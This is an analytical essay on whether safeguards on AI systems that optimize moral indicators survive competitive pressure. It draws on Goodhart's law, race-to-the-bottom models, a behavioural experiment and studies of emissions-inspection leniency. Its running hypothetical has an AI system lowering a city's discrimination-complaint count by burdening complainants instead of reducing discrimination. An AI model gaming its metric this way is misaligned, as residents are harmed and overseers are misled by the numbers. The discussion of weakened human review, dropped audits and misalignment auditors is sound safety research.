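# Whether Costly Safeguards on AI Moral Optimization Survive Competition

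## Moral indicators and the three safeguards on pursuing them

A moral indicator is a measurable quantity, such as a city's rate of discrimination complaints, that people take as evidence that a society or system is becoming morally better. An AI system engages in moral optimization when it chooses actions or outputs to improve one or more of these indicators. The danger is that the indicator improves while the condition behind it stays the same or gets worse. Three safeguards reduce that danger: the system stops once the indicator reaches a good-enough level, a person approves the system's decisions before they take effect, and someone checks the result against a measure the system can't access. All three take time or money or reduce performance, so a developer or government with rivals has a reason to drop them. How often the safeguards survive that pressure is an open question.

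Any moral indicator measures morality only indirectly. The LSE's *Moral progress a controversial yet important idea* distinguishes social progress (gains in well-being and quality of life) from moral progress (advances in ethical beliefs, intentions and behaviour). A complaint rate reflects only behaviour that somebody noticed, resented and reported, and does not directly measure beliefs or intentions.

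### A city that wants fewer complaints

A city might use an AI system to assign caseworkers to landlords, employers and neighbourhoods, with the aim of lowering the rate of discrimination complaints. If residents initially suffer 1,000 incidents of discrimination a year and report one in ten, the city receives 100 complaints. Caseworkers reduce the number of incidents by mediating and warning repeat offenders. But the system can also change office procedure, and after some trials it finds that a longer form or a compulsory appointment during working hours also reduces complaints, without using any caseworkers. Its objective doesn't distinguish between the two methods, because 800 incidents with 10% reported and 1,000 incidents with 8% reported both produce 80 complaints.

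This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to track once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the measures had broken down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and adds that training a deep-learning model consists of improving a score, so in machine learning the measure is the target by definition.

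The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a similar law from social statistics. In an essay first published in 1976, Campbell (2011) argued that the more an indicator counts in public decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of his examples, which resembles the imaginary city, some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers improved it by not recording citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crimes. Outsiders could hardly detect this because there was no independent record of the complaints. Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

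In July 2013 the British government began charging workers to bring claims to employment tribunals, the courts that hear disputes between staff and employers. A discrimination claim taken to a hearing cost £1,200. An analysis of official figures by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, found that 6,017 women pursued sex discrimination claims in the first quarter of 2013 and 1,222 in the first quarter of 2014, a fall of 80%, as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. *The Tribunal Fees Order is unlawful and discriminatory*, by the barrister Bowen (2017), gives a long-term fall of 66–70% for claims of all kinds. Workers who did not submit a claim cited the fees more often than any other reason, according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017). An AI system scored on tribunal claims would have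 registered a large moral improvement within a year, although the claim figures cannot show whether discrimination itself changed.

The damage a bad proxy does depends on how hard the system optimizes it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a metric that helps to improve a system until people use it so heavily that further optimization is ineffective or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) formalizes this by modeling the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and examines how well the measure and the goal still correlate as the measure climbs towards extreme values. The result depends on how probable very large discrepancies are. If they are rare enough, an extreme score still mostly reflects real gains, but if the discrepancy has a long tail, an extreme score probably comes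 from an extreme discrepancy. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

In the city's case, the tail looks long. A longer complaint form would slightly reduce the number of complaints, but closing the complaints office would reduce it to zero, which no amount of casework could do.

Earlier formal work assumed that the goal and the discrepancy vary independently, though they may rarely do so. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, the paper gives an example of over-optimization. These results are about probability distributions, and nobody has measured the tail for a complaints system,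 but they give a reason to think that moderate pressure on an indicator can be safe where extreme pressure is not.

### What each safeguard does, and its price

Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term, means pursuing a goal only up to a set level instead of as far as possible. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described a decision maker who forms an aspiration about how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. He was explaining how people choose when they cannot compute the best choice. The safeguard applies the same rule for a different reason, which is that the measure deserves less trust the further one pushes it. Under this rule, the city tells its system to stop once complaints have fallen by 20%.

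Stopping early forgoes improvement. If honest casework could have brought incidents down to 700, a city that stops at 800 leaves 100 incidents a year that it could have prevented. The rule limits how far the system goes but not how it gets there, so a longer form that brings complaints down to 80 also satisfies it. A system that accepts the first adequate option may well find the form before it finds the casework. Simon also observed that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall in harsher surroundings. A 20% target may therefore look less adequate to a mayor whose neighbour has just announced 60%. Whether those who stop early can survive among rivals who maximize is a separate question.

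Human review closes part of the gap. A person with authority to refuse examines each decision or release before it takes effect. In the city, an officer must approve each change of procedure, and a competent one would reject the longer form immediately. But the city must pay her salary, and her reviews take time. If the system proposes forty changes a month and each takes her half a day, she has a full-time job, and the good changes wait in the same queue as the bad ones. The obvious way to save time and money is to have her read faster. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists two limits on human oversight of AI, which are the speed at which people can decide and automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. Human review can therefore weaken even if the reviewer keeps her post.

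The third safeguard is a withheld measure, which is kept out of the system's objective and training and used only to check the system. The city's withheld measure is a paired-tester audit. Mother Jones' *Closing the Door on Americans' Housing Choices* (2005) describes how these audits work in housing. Two people, one white and one from a minority, pose as equally qualified homeseekers, make the same request to the same landlord or agent, and write down everything they are told and given. If agents repeatedly tell one group that the flat is taken and the other that it is free next month, that is direct evidence of discrimination. The audit doesn't depend on anyone filing a complaint, so a longer complaints form doesn't change the result. Such an audit is the independent record that Campbell found missing in the police departments.

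Paired testing is expensive. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored large paired-testing studies for nearly four decades, according to Turner and James's *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*. National Mortgage News' *One More Study Shows Housing Discrimination Persists* reports that one of them, with more than 8,000 tests, cost $9 million. That is roughly $1,100 a test. Under the usual statistical conventions, the city would need about 3,200 tests in each round to distinguish a drop in unequal treatment from 10% of tests to 8% from chance, which would cost about $3.5 million a round at HUD's price. The expense may be why HUD lists only four national studies, from 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. Even these may understate discrimination, as the researchers who ran the last one conceded. A withheld measure can be imperfect, however, as long as its errors have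 different causes from the indicator's.

Besides paying for several thousand careful observations of discrimination, the city must keep them out of training, even though they are exactly the data that would improve its system. Campbell's account of a school experiment in Texarkana shows what happens otherwise. Private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to items on the final test, and an outside evaluator caught them. Once the audit becomes part of the system's objective, it is no longer an independent check, and the city needs a new audit.

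### Why the costs show first

The officer's salary and the audit fee appear in this year's budget, and anyone can work out how much lower the complaint rate might have gone without the safeguards. Their benefit is harm that does not happen, which the budget does not record. The audit is especially hard to defend while the system behaves well, because its results then agree with the complaint figures, and a treasurer can fairly ask why the city pays for the same information twice. Cancelling the audit saves money at once, but it also removes the check that would have shown the cancellation to be a mistake.

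Delay makes this worse. The tribunal figures had collapsed by early 2014, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the fees until July 2017. Bengio and colleagues argue that private actors have less incentive to invest in AI safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties.

Now add a second city that starts from the same position and uses the same system without the safeguards. The figures are invented.

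| | Incidents | Share reported | Complaints | Published fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either city at the start | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | |
| City with safeguards, a year later | 800 | 10% | 80 | 20% |
| City without safeguards, a year later | 950 | 4% | 38 | 62% |

Voters, journalists and other cities see only the last two columns. The second city reports a fall three times as large, and it probably reported sooner, since no proposal had to wait for an officer. Its residents suffered 150 more incidents. The first city could point to its audit, if enough people care to read it, but the audit covers only that city's record, and the second city has no audit to compare it with. The worry is that careful actors lose to careless ones on the numbers everyone compares, and then drop their safeguards or are replaced by actors who never had any. This reasoning depends on what each side expects the other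 to do, which a game between two firms makes precise.

This pressure can come from market competition between firms or from geopolitical competition between states that fear falling behind. Firms, such as the companies that sell the two cities their systems, feel it from customers and investors. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They also note that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and may hesitate over safety measures that slow development, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting comparable ones.

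Competition between firms and competition between states call for different remedies. One law can bind all the firms in a market, so a regulator could preserve a safeguard that firms would otherwise drop to stay competitive. States have no legislature above them, so the same safeguard may have no such protection. States may also act on mistaken beliefs about their rivals. A firm can usually see when it has lost sales to a rival, but military and strategic programmes are secret, and states have nothing like sales figures to correct their mistakes.

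### Evidence from neighbouring cases

Nobody appears to have put an AI system in charge of a city or a state with moral indicators as its objective, but the idea exists in research. *ProgressGym* (2024) proposes to align AI with moral progress by learning from historical data. It acknowledges that it is hard to see how new moral concepts, rather than more of the existing ones, could emerge from such data, a problem that is relevant to any fixed indicator. Because a research proposal faces no competitors, it cannot show whether a safeguard holds when a competitor drops it.

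The evidence has to come from analogous cases, in which someone kept a burdensome check on a measure or a decision under pressure from rivals. Such cases come from inspection firms, credit rating agencies, AI companies, armed forces and European legislators. Few of these parties were pursuing moral progress, and some of the checks concerned ordinary commercial facts. But as in the city, whoever keeps the safeguard bears the burden promptly, while much of the benefit comes later and goes to other people. Cases without this pattern provide little evidence about the city.

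The same four questions apply to every case. What burden did the safeguard impose? Who bore that burden? Who was harmed when the safeguard weakened? Did anything restore it?

The tribunal fees illustrate how these questions can be answered. Free filing had kept the count of claims reliable, though it was never designed for that purpose. Taxpayers had paid to run the tribunals, but after July 2013 the government shifted part of that cost to claimants, who paid about £32 million in fees by Bowen's account. The fees harmed workers who gave up good claims. The UK Supreme Court held that households on low to middle incomes could often meet the fees only by forgoing an acceptable standard of living, and that the higher band of fees, which covered discrimination claims, put women at a particular disadvantage. The trade union UNISON, acting from outside the government, sued to restore free filing,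 and after four years the court unanimously quashed the fees. No rival had pushed ministers into charging the fees, so the case provides no evidence about the effects of competition.

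## Why one developer's safeguard depends on its rivals

Suppose two firms sell cities systems for handling discrimination complaints. Each firm pays $10 million for a safeguard, such as the officer who reviews changes or the paired-tester audit (all the numbers here are invented). If only one firm drops its safeguard, it can offer cities a faster and larger fall in complaints, and it takes $50 million in sales from its rival. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other. Each firm that drops the safeguard also causes $200 million of expected harm, mostly to residents whose complaints no longer reach anyone. The firm bears a share of that harm, *s*, through lawsuits, cancelled contracts or a damaged reputation, and other people bear the rest.

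The table shows what one firm ends up with, depending on its own choice, its rival's choice and the share of harm borne.

| Rival's choice | Firm's choice | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Keeps | Drops | +30 | −10 | −30 |
| Drops | Keeps | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Drops | Drops | −20 | −60 | −80 |

At s = 10%, a firm does better by dropping the safeguard whether its rival keeps it (+30 against −10) or has dropped it (−20 against −60). Both firms therefore drop it and end at −20, although they would have ended at −10 if both had kept it. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower a standard because the others do or may, and all end with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two firms bear only 40 of the 400 of harm they cause, and others bear the rest.

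Whatever the rival does, dropping the safeguard saves the firm 10 in costs and is worth 50 in sales, which the firm either wins or avoids losing. The firm also bears a share s of the harm, or 200 × s. This equals the gain of 60 at s = 30%, so at s = 40% the firm does better by keeping the safeguard, whatever the rival does. A firm without a rival has no sales at stake, so it would keep the safeguard at any share above 5%. Between 5% and 30%, a firm drops the safeguard only because it has a rival. Below 5%, the firms would agree to drop the safeguard together, so cooperation between them would not help the residents.

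*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the pressure on AI companies to underinvest in safety as a collective action problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the likely result, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep roughly the same positions in the race. This corresponds to the two firms at −20, each with the customers it started with.

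*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that the advantages of winning may be smaller than racers believe, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. In the game, a smaller advantage means that dropping the safeguard wins fewer sales. If it won only 20 in sales, the break-even share would fall from 30% to 15%. So part of this dispute is about numbers nobody has measured. It is harder to use the game to test whether one side's racing makes the other more likely to race, because both firms choose once and neither can react.

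### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

A firm can also weaken a safeguard without removing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is worth 0 to every team. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

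When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning rather than losing raises its expected payoff by its safety level times e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of µ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or their hostility (e) increases, and rises as capability matters more relative to cutting corners (µ).

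Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity lowers the 60% risk to 20%. Knowledge of capability raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But the teams choose their precautions without seeing each other's, so the model can't show what would happen if rivals could check whether a safeguard was still in place.

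These teams cut safety because, under high enmity, a team that comes second has little left to lose from a disaster. Shifting the harm onto outsiders isn't the reason, since the model has no outsiders and the winner loses its entire prize in a disaster.

Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with many teams.

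Later models also disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) considered firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed total of resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In an earlier model by one of the three, Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional competitor makes the players less reckless. Rivalry is dangerous in both models, but whether a third or fourth rival makes matters worse seems to depend on how the race is modeled.

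Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win, as Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), if a catastrophe would hurt all the players equally, the harm appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe would not deter anyone.

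The share of harm a firm bears, s, therefore gives it a reason to keep its safeguard only to the extent that keeping it would avoid that harm. In the two-firm game, a firm that keeps its safeguard avoids its whole share. Suppose instead that s is 40%, so that a firm that drops its safeguard suffers 80 of harm, but that it would suffer 40 of this anyway because of what its rival does. Keeping the safeguard then spares the firm only 40, which is less than the 60 it gains by dropping it.

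In the 2026 model, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. Such a promise would achieve nothing in the simple two-firm game at s = 10%, because the rival does better by dropping its safeguard whatever the first firm does. A promise helps when a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does.

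That can happen if a firm loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. Suppose a firm that drops the safeguard alone gains only 30 in sales, but a firm that keeps it alone loses 70, because investors leave along with the customers. At s = 30%, a firm should keep the safeguard if its rival does (−10 against −30) and drop it if its rival does (−60 against −80). It is then stable for both firms to keep the safeguard or for both to drop it, and the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. AI companies' conditional pledges to pause development make sense only in this kind of situation.

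### Launching too early and waiting too long

Proper review often delays a system's release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled that delay with two firms and two periods. A firm can launch its AI at once, or test it privately during the first period and then decide whether to launch. If the AI is safe, a firm alone in the market earns 1 per period. If it is unsafe, society suffers a harm D, and the firm pays L of that in liability. A launch reveals whether the AI is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. Private testing never raises a false alarm but may miss a real fault. The two firms' risks are correlated because many AI products derive from a few underlying models. A firm that launches first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later.

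A worked example shows how the size of that first-mover advantage matters. Suppose that private testing is perfect, that each AI has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that the correlation between the two is 0.5, that liability is 4.5, and that both periods count equally. A firm that launches alone at once has an 80% chance of earning 1 and a 20% chance of losing 4.5, so it expects to lose 0.1 in the first period. Waiting would cost it nothing if it had no rival. With a rival, the outcome depends on how much of the market the early firm keeps:

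- If it keeps 70%, launching first is worth 0.144 in later sales, which exceeds the loss of 0.1. Both firms launch at once, whatever each expects of the other.
- If it keeps 60%, launching first is worth 0.072. Neither firm would launch alone, but if both launch they split the market and the loss, and each expects to lose only 0.05. A firm that expects its rival to launch therefore launches too.
- If it keeps 55%, launching first is worth 0.036, and both firms wait.

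The 60% case has two stable outcomes, like the game in which falling behind is especially damaging. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse one to the "fear of missing out". A premature launch also becomes more likely as the safety of the two AIs becomes more correlated. If one AI is safe, the other is then more likely to be safe too, so each firm expects to face a competitor later and has more reason to secure customers now.

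Competition can also make firms launch too late, as measured by their combined profits. If the two AIs share exactly the same risk, each firm can learn all it needs to know about that risk from its rival's launch, without launching its own AI. This information is valuable when private testing is imprecise, so each firm has a reason to let its rival go first. Only one firm may launch, or neither, even when the two together would earn more if both launched at once. In the model, as the chance that the AI is unsafe rises, firms go from launching too early to launching too late. At still higher risk, neither would launch early even if they coordinated. When the potential harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that welfare is generally highest if nobody launches in the first period, so some of this waiting may benefit the rest of society.

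Their analysis also suggests what share of the harm a firm should bear. For a firm without a rival, private and social incentives agree when liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is the benefit to consumers relative to the firm's profit. If consumers gain three times what the firm earns, the firm should bear a quarter of the harm, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. But a quarter would be too little in the two-firm game, where the break-even share is 30%. Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their own model. Correct liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still launch early to get ahead of the other. They suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making systems less similar, and regulating directly where that isn't possible.

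### How people behave in a race

All these models assume players who calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 338. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

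The winner of a race could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it, and the chance of this was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over a race of average length, two people who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

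From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. A person's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. These results fit poorly with the two-firm game, in which behaviour switches sharply once the player bears enough of the harm. The researchers calculated that in a simplified version of the race, the best strategy changes between 60% and 90%, from opening with Unsafe to opening with Safe and then copying the rival.

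The rival's last move mattered more. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

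Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment does not establish it, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it stopped being significant when the analysis left out each person's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was slightly in the opposite direction.

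Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns are associations that do not isolate the effect of one move on the next. The experiment also left out harm to residents, which matters most in the complaints case, because a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The players had no regulators or reputations, faced only one rival each, and played for a few pounds. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not measure how much competition itself changed behaviour.

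Testing whether competition makes people less moral requires comparing people who compete with people who don't. Even if competition turned out to have little effect on morals, the two-firm game would end the same way, because a manager with ordinary scruples who looks only at the payoffs would drop the safeguard at s = 10%.

### When competition rewards the safeguard

The game assumes that customers move to the firm without the safeguard. By contrast, Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competitive pressure to release new models has also given AI companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model then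 scores the result. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the models became more capable.

If Rinehart is right, the sales figure in the game changes sign. If cities preferred the audited system, a firm that dropped the audit would lose customers. If dropping it saved 10 but lost 20 in sales, the firm would keep the audit even if it bore none of the harm. Something like this probably happens with faults that customers notice. A model that ignores instructions or invents facts is a worse product, and a company that fixes it can charge for the improvement.

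*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar point about AI accidents, arguing that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest substantially in preventing many kinds of accident. It also argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The complaints system has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The mayor who buys it sees the complaint figures, but the people harmed by a longer form are not the customers. Competition for the mayor's business therefore rewards the safeguard only if the mayor asks to see the audit.

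The fall in misalignment scores is also weak evidence about the effect of competition. Rinehart makes an exception for xAI, which he calls "a different story altogether", even though it competes for much the same customers. The scores might have fallen because researchers learned how to lower them, which they could have done without rivals. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcoming the auditor's score as a metric that developers can improve step by step. That makes the score a target, and by Goodhart's law it may then become a less reliable measure of misalignment. Rinehart also says that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

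Drug makers rarely compete by skipping trials, even though trials take years and the first company to sell a new kind of medicine can earn a great deal. This suggests that competition doesn't always erode safeguards. A common explanation is that approval rules and liability make a drug maker bear more of the harm it causes. Liability has the same effect in the game. If courts raise a firm's share of the harm from 10% to 40%, keeping the safeguard becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

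But a firm can't pay more than it owns. At s = 40% it would owe 80, so a firm with only 40 in assets effectively bears 20% of the harm, which is too little to make it keep the safeguard. Victims must also be able to show who hurt them. A patient can usually say which pill she took, but a tenant who gave up on a long complaint form may never learn that software had proposed the form.

Approval rules do more than raise the firm's share of the harm. If a regulator must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, a company that skips the trials loses both the 50 in extra sales and the customers it would otherwise have had. It would therefore run the trials even if it bore none of the harm, provided that the sales are worth more than the trials cost. The rule also binds its rival, so both firms pay 10 and neither falls behind. That may explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. Bueno de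 Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such calls need not be purely public-spirited, because common rules relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

The two firms selling complaints systems face no such regulator, and a city that wanted one would have to decide who inspects the systems. Requiring approval protects a safeguard only if the inspector is willing to refuse. Where firms choose and pay their own inspectors, an inspector who refuses too often may lose clients to a more lenient one.

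## Private inspectors paid by those they inspect

Federal rules require many American states to test cars' emissions, and most of those states license private businesses to do the testing. In New York State, these include repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers. Owners choose who tests their car, and if it fails they can try another garage. This inspection shopping puts strict garages at a disadvantage, because owners look for the inspector most likely to pass them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether garages with more rivals nearby pass more cars.

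### Why a garage passes a dirty car

New York State fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less. They could offer a shorter wait, but owners care most about passing. A satisfied owner may come back for repairs, which are worth far more to the garage than the test fee. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross profit.

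A garage that fails a car may also get paid to repair it. But the owner can have it retested elsewhere, and New York exempted cars for a year if they still failed after $450 of repairs. On average, 42% of cars returned to the same garage the following year, and a failed test made owners 11% less likely to return. If that means the return rate falls from 42% to about 37%, and returning owners spend as much as the Jeep's owner, the garage loses roughly $50 a year in profit for each car it fails, nearly twice the higher test fee. Garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to lose the owners whose cars they failed.

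Cheating was easy. Cars built since 1996 carry a computer that monitors the engine and stores a code when it finds a fault, and inspectors test a car by reading that computer. A mechanic could erase the codes beforehand, or connect the test equipment to a clean car of the same model. Inspectors earned hourly wages, and undercover operations rarely found them taking bribes, so leniency was probably the garage's policy rather than something inspectors did for their own gain.

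The pollution from a falsely passed car harms everyone who breathes the air, and the garage bears almost none of that harm itself. It does risk losing its licence. In 2010, the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on garages. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting fewer than 2% of garages in total. Garages might not even want a joint agreement to be strict, because an old car that stays on the road needs more repairs than the newer one that would replace it. They may therefore resemble the two firms in the game when each bears less than 5% of the harm and both would prefer to drop the safeguard together.

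### How much leniency rivals added

Bennett and colleagues obtained records of 28,001,355 tests conducted at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. To measure competition, they counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each one. The average test took place at a garage with 1.6 others within that distance, although 5,265 of the facilities had none.

Cars passed 93% of the tests. Each additional garage nearby was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.089 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the car's mileage, age, make and model, the year and the area. That is roughly one fewer failure per 1,000 cars, of which about 70 would otherwise fail.

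The researchers estimate that this amounts to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, compared with about two million failures. This probably understates the effect of competition, because a garage with no rival within two blocks may have several within a mile, and some owners will drive that far for a pass. When Bennett and colleagues let the effect vary with the number of rivals, the effect of the first rival was about three times as large as the average estimate. Each further rival added less, but the estimated pass rate kept rising up to the sixth. In earlier research on prices, by contrast, new competitors had almost no effect once a market had three to five firms.

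A small number of false passes can do a lot of damage, because the dirtiest 1% of cars produce a fifth of all emissions. If the falsely passed cars came from this group, each would pollute as much as twenty average cars, and 39,000 of them would pollute as much as 780,000. Bennett and colleagues put the figure at a million. But the test detects faults and doesn't measure exhaust, so the records can't show how dirty these cars were.

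Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict garages more than it raised the share of lenient ones. Among garages that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of the others. The difference at the lenient end was too small to rule out chance.

### Whether competition was the cause

Garages in crowded districts could pass more cars for reasons unrelated to competition. Their mechanics might learn tricks from each other, for example, or their customers might look after their cars better. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared groups of garages and cars that competition should have affected differently.

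| Garages or cars | Change in pass rate per further garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars of model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars of model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.293 |
| Established garages | +0.073 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Garages open to the public | +0.088 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |

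The comparison by model year relies on a difference in the test rules. After a mechanic erases the fault codes, the car's computer marks its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two incomplete self-checks, but newer cars could have only one. Researchers at the University of California found that erasing the codes could let half of a group of failing cars pass under the looser rule, and about a quarter under the tighter one. If garages with rivals erase more codes, competition should mainly raise the pass rate of older cars, and the data show this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because it sets all the cars from 1996–2000 against all the newer ones, and older cars fail more often, so a lenient garage has more failures to hide.

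New garages couldn't use low prices to attract their first customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year, so they had much to gain from a reputation for leniency. Their pass rates rose four times as steeply with the number of nearby rivals as those of established garages. But with no rivals nearby, new garages had a pass rate almost one percentage point below that of established ones. On these figures, new garages became the more lenient group only with five or more rivals nearby, and 94% of all garages had four or fewer. Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that new garages lead the race to the bottom therefore seems too strong.

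The effect disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less readily. It also disappeared at 442 garages that had no customers to lose, because they belong to organisations such as police departments and electricity companies and test only those organisations' vehicles. But pass rates at these garages fell as the number of neighbouring garages rose, which the absence of competition can't explain. Crowded districts may differ from quiet ones in ways that the adjustments missed.

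It is hard to think of a single alternative explanation that fits all these patterns. But garages choose where to open, and some may choose districts where owners already expect an easy test, so Bennett and colleagues accept that their results don't definitively establish a cause. They also inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing it directly.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, could also choose their own inspectors. The system grew out of a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the state government for failing to keep industrial waste out of an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by an organisation that funds evaluations of public policy. The Gujarat High Court then required highly polluting plants to be audited every year by an outside firm. Each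 plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

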